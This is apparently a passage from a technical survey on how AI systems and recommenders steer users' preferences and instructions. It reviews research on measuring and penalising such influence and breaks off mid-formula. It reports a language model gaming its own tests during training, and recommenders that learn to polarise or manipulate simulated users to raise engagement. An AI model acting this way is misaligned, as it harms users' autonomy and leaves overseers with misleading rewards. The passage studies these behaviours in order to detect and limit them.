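To measure steering, a developer can run two policies under comparable conditions and compare the distributions of learned rewards or received instructions. With the two original supervisors, the share of task 1 is 0.9 under one policy and 0.2 under the other, a shift of 0.7. With more than two possible instructions, the developer can measure the shift as half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. If the developer assigned 100 days at random to each supervisor, the standard error of the estimated shift would be about 0.05, so a shift of 0.7 would be easy to detect.

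The shift is smaller when measured against a baseline in which the supervisors take turns. Task 1 comes up 55% of the time under that baseline, so an assistant that always asks A has shifted its instructions by 0.35 and gained 2.1.

The shift and the gain are separate quantities. If both tasks gave a reward of 7, the shift between A and B would still be 0.7, but the assistant would gain nothing by it. The shift is still a warning sign, because the incentive would appear as soon as the rewards differed. Armstrong and colleagues prove in general that, for any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions makes the agent's best policy strictly dominated.

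A shift of zero applies only to the policies tested, and other policies may still produce a shift. With the independent supervisors, comparing "always ask A" with "always ask B" gives zero, but the policy of reading A's notes first raises the share of task 1 from 60% to 84%.

### Language models that set their own tests or ask questions

In one *MONA* experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, partly decided how its own work would be judged. The model read a programming problem, wrote test cases for it, and then wrote code that had to pass them. During training it earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward went up while its score on separate, high-quality tests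 stayed low. The paper's step-by-step training method prevented this. The setup was designed to encourage this fault, so the experiment shows that a language model can learn to steer its instructions but not how often deployed models do.

Assistants can also affect later instructions by asking questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that either asked two clarifying questions before answering or answered straight away. The tasks were everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Two of every three answers broke one of the user's stated requirements, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week.

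People accepted 60% of answers unchanged when they had first answered questions, compared with 46% when they had not. For faulty answers, the rates were 52% and 39%. People were also more satisfied after answering questions, and spent an average of 55 seconds reading the answer instead of 81.

Users' next instruction was 14 percentage points more likely to be "leave it as it is" when the assistant asked questions. Some of this difference may reflect better-fitted answers rather than the questions themselves, because the assistant that asked questions fitted its answers to what people told it, while the other picked between the options at random. A fairer test of the questions would give both groups equally well-fitted answers.

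The assistants that Kim and colleagues studied introduced many of the requirements in real conversations, but their share of the requirements doesn't measure a shift because there was no second policy to compare them with. The booking assistant that talked users out of their trips would show a clear shift if a developer compared how many users still wanted to go after talking to it and after talking to an assistant with a different policy.

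### Answers that form when someone asks

The stock report made steering pointless because it existed before anyone asked about it, whereas people often form their preferences only when asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people made up their answers on the spot. In one classic survey, many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People also choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate.

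If the wording of a question affects the answer, an assistant that controls the wording is in much the same position as one that can choose its supervisor. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording alone. They taught participants how a simple driving game awards points, then had them compare pairs of routes. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?". The second wording moved answers slightly but significantly towards the route that had collected more points so far, and changed the reward function that an algorithm learned from the answers.

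Each group had only nine people, and a third wording had no significant effect on the answers. In a follow-up with random events in the game, a question meant to produce one pattern of answers significantly increased a different one. The participants all knew the same scoring rules, so people's reports of a fact can depend on the question even when they all know the same fact.

A developer therefore needs to know how much people's answers vary when the assistant does nothing different, because only a larger shift is good evidence of steering. To measure this variation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions at different times and in equivalent wordings. In data they analysed, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

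Even then, the definition of "uninfluenceable" may not apply, because a person may have no preference until the assistant asks. For example, someone may never have thought about window seats before the question. Dynamic-reward models, in which a person's reward function can change during the interaction, don't assume that an earlier preference exists. A developer can still measure how much the answer changes between two ways of asking, but that doesn't establish which answer the assistant should have followed.

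## Which preferences influence is measured against

Even a clear preference can change while someone uses an AI system, and then somebody has to decide which version counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Suppose the assistant has meanwhile learned that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, feels happy about it, and sincerely gives the assistant high ratings.

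A developer who wants to evaluate the assistant's influence on Alice has to make two choices, both of which are partly value judgements. The first is what to assume the assistant would otherwise have done, because the measured change in her preferences depends on that assumption. The second is whether to use Alice's judgement from before the influence or from after it to decide whether the influence was bad.

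### Compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues compare a system's policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. Let θₜ be the person's state of mind at step t, out of H steps. The policy influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

Preference changes that would have happened anyway, such as those that come with age, don't count as influence because they appear on both sides of the comparison. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person in this sense. Like Carey's impact incentive, this definition includes side effects, so it is broader than the control incentive in causal diagrams.

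However, it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean, because a recommender, for example, has to show something. Studies of social media most often use a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline, but others use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. Suppose 45% of a platform's users hold some partisan view after three months, and the figure would have been 40% with a chronological feed, 30% with random posts and 20% without the platform. The platform's influence is then 5, 15 or 25 percentage points, depending on the baseline. All three figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of the ranking and the last the effect of the whole product.

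The baseline can determine which action counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. They treat showing news as doing nothing, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, switching to news would count as influence instead.

### A model of a person who changes

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which also includes the person's cognitive state θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's actions can change both the world and the person:

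T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. R_θ also assigns rewards to actions the system takes when the person is in some other state, so the earlier Alice can have a view about what the later Alice should eat.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. With his original outlook, Bob values each step in which the system does nothing at 10 and each exposure at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values each exposure at 100 and each step in which the system does nothing at −100.

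Under real-time reward, Bob's judgement at each step determines the score for that step. The first exposure costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so over H steps the two policies score

always show conspiracies: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

do nothing: 10H.

Doing nothing is better over one or two steps. Over three steps, showing conspiracies wins by 100 to 30, and its lead keeps growing. Under initial reward, Bob's original judgement applies to every step, so showing conspiracies scores −100H and always loses. Over ten steps, the totals are:

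| Whose judgement counts | Do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each step (real-time reward) | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end (final reward) | 100 | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but the altered Bob always wants to, even if he stops believing them.

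Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and wants it to keep doing so. The original Bob may seem obviously right, and many people who side with him would also side with the energised Diana, although others would find the nudge paternalistic. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can favour both the original Bob and the energised Diana.

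The numbers may leave out something important, perhaps that the conspiracy theories are false and exercise really is good for Diana. But a designer who adds this to the model has to decide that it matters and how much, which is again a value judgement.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system when people's preferences can change. One of them, real-time reward, is roughly what a recommender pursues when it uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The argument for it is that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it. But it rewards undue influence whenever changing a person makes them easier to please and the system has enough time to benefit.

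Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off with 800 than with 100 assumes that a point awarded by the original Bob is worth the same as one awarded by the altered Bob. Comparing the scores also gives both of them a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could prevent the change by rating exposure at −10,000, and the altered Bob could then raise his own ratings until the change scored higher again.

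Real-time reward can also favour an action that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a person at first rates the system doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0, but once influenced rates these at 25 and 20. In both states, the person prefers that the system do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the person rates both options higher once influenced.

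Final reward scores every step by the person's judgement at the end. Standard RLHF resembles this if each word of a response counts as a step, because raters read the whole response before they judge it. People often understand an experience better afterwards, but the system has had the most opportunity to shape this last judgement, so final reward creates an even stronger incentive to influence people than real-time reward does. With Bob, a single exposure is enough, since he now values it at 100, whereas doing nothing would have earned 10. The simulated shoppers gave feedback of this kind when they rated an assistant before finding out whether their television had 8K resolution.

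Initial reward avoids this by using only the preferences the person had at the start. A developer does something similar by learning a user's reward function once and then training a system to maximise it over long conversations. The recommender that maximises the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions is also similar. Cutting the causal path through the later opinions is therefore partly a normative choice, because it gives the original opinions authority over the later ones.

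This can cause preference lock-in, in which a system keeps people as they were when the developer measured their preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, showing him conspiracies for ten steps scores 1,000 and doing nothing scores −1,000. If he later lost interest by chance, the highest-scoring policy would draw him back in. Remeasuring his preferences periodically might not help, because he would say he still wanted the conspiracy theories.

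A system that optimizes initial reward may still change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never starts without encouragement. An assistant that serves this original ambition pushes him into poetry, which he turns out to hate. The assistant then keeps him writing, although he now rates every step at −10.

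Four of the other notions try to repair these faults:

- **Natural-shifts reward** uses the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system, which researchers have approximated in simulations with a random recommender. This allows for ordinary change, so it avoids freezing people's initial preferences, but it gives the system no credit for helping people improve on what would have happened anyway. It can still reward undue influence, since Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant and it would therefore still push him into poetry.
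- **Constrained real-time reward** allows only policies that leave the person's cognitive states evolving as they would have without the system. It rules out influence altogether, but in most of the paper's examples it also forbids everything except doing nothing.
- **Myopic reward** counts only the next step. It leaves the original Bob alone, but it keeps the altered Bob supplied with conspiracy theories and can still favour clickbait, whose costs come later.
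- **Privileged reward** uses whichever cognitive state the designer considers correct, perhaps that of an ideally informed version of the person. The results depend on that choice. If the designer picks the altered Bob, it rewards undue influence and locks his preferences in.

The last notion permits only influence that is unambiguously desirable. Let EU_θ(π) be the total value of a policy as judged from state θ. A policy is allowed if

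EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Among the allowed policies, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this rule ParetoUD. It doesn't require comparing the original Bob's points with the altered Bob's, because each version only compares the policy with doing nothing.

ParetoUD can permit a lot of influence if the different versions of a person agree. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. In Bob's case, his original judgement rules out showing him even one conspiracy theory, so the system has to do nothing.

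Under ParetoUD, the preferences a person would have in any reachable state can rule out a behaviour, even if nobody should ever bring that state about. Suppose a tutoring system could make a pupil hate learning if it behaved badly enough. That version of the pupil might rate good tutoring below no tutoring, which would rule out good tutoring even if the system was never going to behave badly. The more ways a system has to change people, the less ParetoUD is likely to permit.

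### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD is too conservative, because doing nothing always passes the test and may often be the only policy that does. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to limit it. Their bounded-influence rule compares a policy π with a reference policy π₀ by measuring the distance d between the average preferences that each would produce at step t:

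Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

A system may use the policy only if it satisfies two limits:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B limits the total influence over the period, and δ_max limits the influence at each step. Suppose a reader's appetite for political news would stay at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 under the reference policy, and a recommender raises it by 2 points a week. Over five weeks, the weekly gaps from the reference level are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They add up to 30 points, which count against B.

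Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their definition limits the distance from the reference. With a cap of 5, the recommender breaks the rule in the third week, although the reader's appetite never moves by more than 2 points in a week. To limit the speed, a designer would have to cap how much the distance changes from one step to the next.

The budget also penalises lasting changes heavily. If a music service raises someone's interest in jazz by 2 points in the first week and then has no further effect, the 2-point gap still counts against the budget every week it lasts, so a budget of 40 runs out after 20 weeks.

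Because the rule compares averages, opposite changes can cancel out. A system that is equally likely to move a reader's preference from 50 to 20 or to 80 leaves the average at 50, so it appears to have no influence. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of preferences would detect this influence.

The rule doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints. One requires that people would not reject what happened, judging by their final preferences. On its own, this constraint would have the same weakness as final reward, but the budget limits how far the system can move people towards approving. Another requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences do not grow on average. This would count against an assistant that talked users out of their trips by misleading them about the destination, even if what they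 wanted changed only slightly.

### Who sets the reference?

Kanwal and Tran leave the reference policy and the size of the budget open, and say that choosing them involves normative commitments. They suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as the reference. If a pupil comes to love algebra while using the system, their preferences may be the same as they would have been with a human tutor, even though they are very different from what they would have been with no tutor.

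A no-intervention baseline has a more serious problem if the person's existing preferences are harmful. A smoker might keep craving cigarettes without help, so an app designed to reduce the craving would use up its influence budget by doing so. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient in cases such as addiction and discrimination.

If the developer sets the reference, it also determines how large its own influence appears. For example, a platform that polarises its users will seem to have no effect if it is compared with a rival that polarises its users just as much. Carroll and colleagues point out that developers' economic incentives often conflict with users' well-being, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to developers alone.

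Users don't agree on a neutral reference either. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. Of those worried about bias, some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. A system that one of these groups considered neutral might look biased to the other.

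A regulator or independent auditor could at least require developers to publish results against several baselines. In the example of the partisan view, reporting 5, 15 and 25 points together would give readers more information than any one figure. But someone would still have to decide which figure a legal limit applied to.

### Earlier or later preferences?

The best argument for holding people to their earlier preferences is that the system can't have produced them. A developer can record them before the first interaction and use them to detect changes that later ratings would hide. People also sometimes want others to hold them to an earlier decision, as Alice did when she asked the assistant to refuse her future requests. That instruction wouldn't protect her if the assistant could escape it by changing her mind.

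People have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Advertising or another recommender may also have shaped the preferences a person had when the developer started measuring.

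How much weight a later preference deserves also depends on why it changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral choices shift over time. A developer could give more weight to recent choices if the shift reflects better reasoning, but should use a method that is robust to noise if the shift is random variation. The choices alone may not show which explanation is right, and a third possibility is that the AI system caused the shift.

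Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards judge themselves better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests that people should approve both before and after. This is close to ParetoUD, but it counts only the person's judgements before and after the nudge, not those of every version of the person the system could have produced.

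A developer could apply Pettigrew's test by asking users in advance which changes they would welcome and asking them again later. A user might want a music service to broaden their taste but not want a news service to change their politics. The test would protect Bob, who would object beforehand to becoming a conspiracy theorist. But it could stop a chatbot from helping Charlie if he objected beforehand to changing the thoughts that were making him ill.

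## Predicting and penalising preference shifts in simulated recommenders

After choosing a baseline, a developer still has to work out how a recommender would change its users relative to that baseline, preferably before release. Much of the research on this uses simulated users. A researcher who programs the users knows what each one wants at every step, whereas nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Simulations can also show whether a learning system acts on an incentive to influence people, which a causal diagram doesn't show.

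### Learners that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by changing readers' interests or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Not every such shift is bad. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the data it receives.

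An incentive is "hidden" from a learner if acting on it would raise the score but the learner wouldn't learn to do so, however much training it had. This can happen if the learner never sees the later effects of its choices. Krueger and colleagues worry that designers rely on incentives staying hidden without realising it. A designer might reveal an incentive to the learner by switching to another training method, even if the scoring stays the same.

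To detect this, they built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should act on any incentive that its training reveals. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimises the expected error in the current round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error, but removes the other number's whole variance from the next round's error.

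In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. Per round, an agent that always cooperates scores 0, while one that always defects loses half a point. Krueger and colleagues told the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

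Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time, but population-based training often failed them when the population was large. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimises only its current score, but one that happens to have made its own future easier will score well later, and the method will then copy it.

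Agents sometimes failed even without this selection. Krueger and colleagues trained five agents with Q-learning and gave future rewards no weight, yet three of the agents still cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it tends to see cooperation and high rewards together. Designers often use a short horizon as a safeguard against influence, and this result suggests that they need to check that it works.

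Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing the top article always raises the reader's interest in its topic. Readers who like the article become more likely to return, and the others become less likely to. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts the click.

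Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed the readership and the readers' interests faster. After a few hundred steps, the whole audience was typically a single type of reader. Better predictions might explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but smaller ones at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulated readers to change under any recommender, and they found that the training method alone can increase that change.

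Context swapping, the proposed remedy, keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner benefits from its investment. This nearly eliminated the problem in the unit tests, though agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site. It also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be hard to guarantee for groups of real users.

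### Polarise first, satisfy later

Platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning to raise engagement over a whole series of recommendations, which directly rewards a system for changing users in ways that increase their later engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Their "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others.

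When a user sees a post from the opposing side, their click rate for posts from their own side goes up, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research that found that seeing many opposing views can make people more polarised.

Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user if nothing changed. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts are enough to bring the user to the 75% limit. Those eight get 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing posts that follow get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

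Kasirzadeh and Evans used plain Q-learning because it provably converges towards the best policy, unlike the deep-learning version that platforms prefer. The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, finding out what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts until about halfway through, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on. For centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, it followed their existing preferences.

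A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on the manipulative policy even though a safer one did about as well. However, the crude policy also polarises the user, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side.

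Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a policy exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected users' preferences. Researchers can test this in a simulator by switching off the polarisation rule and retraining, but they cannot switch off the effect of recommendations on real users.

They also argue that most fixes for reward tampering don't apply here, because the user's opinions are part of the environment, not the reward function. The one fix that might apply is scoring predicted clicks instead of actual ones, as in the redesigned recommender, but the designer then needs to know how people's preferences would have changed without the system.

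### Learning how users change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues try to learn how recommenders shift users' preferences, using records of what users saw and chose. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and an item of content as a vector x. The item's value to the user is x·uₜ. In their experiments, both vectors are points on the unit circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

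The recommender can't observe the preferences or the values. It knows only which slate, or menu of content, it offered and what the user picked. To get from choices to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, in which the probability that a user picks item x from slate s is proportional to

(share of x in s) × exp(β x·uₜ).

Users therefore favour items that are common in the slate and close to their preferences. The number β sets how consistently they do so, and at β = 0 their preferences make no difference.

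The simulated users start with preferences around 130° on the circle. At each step, they tend to adopt preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy, and they expect future slates to contain even more of whatever dominates the current one. Carroll and colleagues adapted this behaviour from an economic theory of chosen preferences. They also made users choose more consistently around 270° (β = 4) than around 80° (β = 1). A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it has an incentive to move them towards 270°.

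The estimation method is given the choice model but not the rules by which preferences change. Carroll and colleagues used 7,500 ten-step histories for training and 2,500 for validation. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to estimate each user's next preferences. The choice model turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and training compares the prediction with the user's actual choice. The network is never given users' true preferences, but it can predict choices well only if it learns how preferences respond to earlier slates.

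A developer can then simulate users under a policy that nobody has deployed:

1. The network estimates a user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy picks the next slate from the same history.
3. The choice model gives the probability of each choice, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to the first step.

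Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how preferences would develop. On the validation histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules.

Existing users are harder to model because earlier recommenders have already affected them. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have changed under a different policy from the start. These counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

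### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust and treat large departures from them as a reason to investigate, without trying to define a bad preference shift. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a person who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Since no such person exists, they use the changes that would occur under a random recommender.

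Let xₜ be the item the user picks under the recommender, uₜ the user's preferences at that point, and vₜ the preferences they would have had under a safe shift. The distance between the two is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ].

D is how much more the user values the chosen items now than the same user would have after a safe shift. Suppose a recommender has turned a folk fan into a dance fan. The user now values the dance tracks they pick highly but would have valued them little as a folk fan, so D is large.

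D measures preferences only through the items the user picks, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If a user's preferences move from 100° to 160° and they pick an item at 130°, the item is 30° from both, so they value it equally before and after. D is then zero, although their preferences have moved by 60°. D can also be negative.

The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement. Let R_now, R_initial and R_natural be the total value of the chosen items according to the user's current, initial and natural preferences. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective is

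R_now − ν₁(R_now − R_initial) − ν₂(R_now − R_natural)

= (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)R_now + ν₁R_initial + ν₂R_natural.

Carroll and colleagues give the three totals equal weight, which corresponds to setting both penalties to one third. The system then maximises the sum of the real-time, initial and natural-shifts rewards from the earlier comparison of objectives. They describe this as hedging their bets about how heavily to penalise preference shifts. The system still has an incentive to change users' preferences, because R_now is part of the score, but the other two terms can outweigh that incentive.

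### The price of the penalty

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored recommenders with full access to the simulated users' true preferences. They compared reinforcement learning, which aims at long-term reward, with a myopic version that considers only the next step. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, and the last column subtracts the value by initial preferences from the value by current ones:

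| Training | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum | Distance from initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 2.59 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 |

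Unpenalised reinforcement learning gets the most engagement, 7.49, but the items it recommends score −0.08 under the users' initial preferences, so on average they are roughly orthogonal to what the users originally wanted. A developer who looked only at engagement would choose this recommender, even though it shifted users' preferences the most.

The myopic recommender's distance is 3.72, about half as large. The simulated users adapt to whatever it shows them, even though it doesn't plan to change them, so a short horizon reduces the shift without preventing it.

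With the penalty, reinforcement learning produces items worth 6.21 by the users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their current ones. The distance is negative because the users would have valued these items slightly more at the start than when they picked them.

The penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with the unpenalised myopic recommender, the loss is only 8%, so how much engagement a platform would give up depends on which recommender it would otherwise use.

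Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender to maximise the quantity in the "Sum" column, so its lead there is weaker evidence for the penalty than their plots of users' preferences. In those plots, unpenalised reinforcement learning gathers users in one small region of the circle, while the penalised version leaves them closer to their initial and natural preferences.

### Estimated and true scores

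A real developer would not know users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise with the learned model. They used it to score the reinforcement-learning policies, and also to train new ones. In the table, "original users" are the simulated people with known preferences and "learned model" is the transformer's imitation of them:

| Policy | True sum | Estimated sum | True distance from initial | Estimated distance |
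|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on original users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 7.57 | 4.30 |
| Penalised, trained on original users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −0.93 | −0.15 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 7.64 | 7.29 |
| Penalised, trained on learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.13 | 0.84 |

The estimated scores, like the true ones, are far higher for the two penalised policies than for the two unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues take this as initial evidence that a developer could assess and train recommenders without observing preferences. The penalised policy trained only on the learned model scored 15.52 with the original users, close to the 16.05 of the policy trained on them directly.

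However, the estimates reverse the order of the two penalised policies. Their true scores differ by only about half a point, while the estimates are off by up to 3.8 points. The method can therefore distinguish a drastic policy from a mild one, but it may not be able to rank two mild ones.

The model also overrated both unpenalised policies, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch, and underrated both penalised ones. For the unpenalised policy trained on the original users, it estimated a distance of 4.30 when the true one was 7.57. A company that relied on this estimate and set a limit of 5 would have approved the policy.

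### What the method takes for granted

The choice model matters because the same behaviour can reflect different preferences. Suppose someone goes from picking football over opera 73% of the time to picking it 88% of the time. Under the choice model, their preference for football over opera could have doubled in strength. Or their preferences could be the same and β could have doubled, so that they choose less randomly. The method can distinguish these explanations only if the developer has correctly described how β behaves.

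When Carroll and colleagues used the wrong values of β in their choice model, the preference estimates were still close to those of the exact calculation, though larger errors in β gave worse results. A wrong choice model also tended to predict choices less well, which a developer can observe. But two sets of preferences can sometimes imply exactly the same choices, in which case a developer can't tell from choices alone which is right. Carroll and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their simulation.

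The simulated users are also simpler than real ones. They have to pick something from every slate and never stop using the service. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as on the feed's content, and these dynamics might take far more data to learn. They also chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to influence users, and caution that it won't do so in every setting.

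Real users may also resist having their opinions shifted. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who dislike such shifts and can respond by clicking less. In the model, the opinions of users who kept clicking at a fixed rate drifted the most, while users who steadily clicked less returned to their original opinions but in the long run got no benefit from the platform. A predictive model that learned from passive users could overestimate how far the opinions of resistant users would move.

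The forecasts also have to be accurate for policies missing from the data. Carroll and colleagues tested this with the random recommender and got forecasts close to the true shifts. But about 40% of the slates in their data came from the random feed, because half of the histories came from a policy that showed it 80% of the time. Unpenalised reinforcement learning is a harder test because it leads users to preferences that the logged policies seldom produced. This may be why the model underestimated the resulting shift so badly.

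### Rival models of changing taste

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether the theory of chosen preferences describes people who use recommenders. They base their own models on three effects from psychology.

One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. In one experiment they cite, people's ratings of a product's proportions rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each additional viewing. In their model, each item x moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it:

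uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γ(xₜ − uₜ).

The second is operant conditioning, in which people move towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that is worse. The third is hedonic adaptation, in which preferences drift back to a personal baseline whatever the feed contains.

Suppose a recommender keeps showing sport to someone with no interest in it. Their interest starts at 0, and the sport content pulls it towards 1. With γ = 0.1, mere exposure raises their interest to 0.65 after ten items. Under hedonic adaptation with a baseline of 0, it stays at 0. Under operant conditioning, Curmei and colleagues found that repeatedly showing the same item made preferences swing up and down, so the measured effect would depend on the time of measurement.

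The choice of model also affects whether a random feed can serve as a baseline for no influence. Under mere exposure, the pulls of random items cancel out on average, so each item weakens the user's existing preferences by a tenth. After ten items, only 35% of their original strength is left. Compared with this baseline, a recommender that kept a user's tastes intact would seem to have shifted them. Even in Carroll and colleagues' own simulation, the random feed lets users drift towards 80°.

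*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. It cites a proof that under this model, showing everyone the same uniformly random content eventually splits them into two opposing camps. A random feed would then polarise people, so it would not be a neutral baseline.

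In their version, an item x changes a user's preferences uₜ to

uₜ + η(uₜ·x)x,

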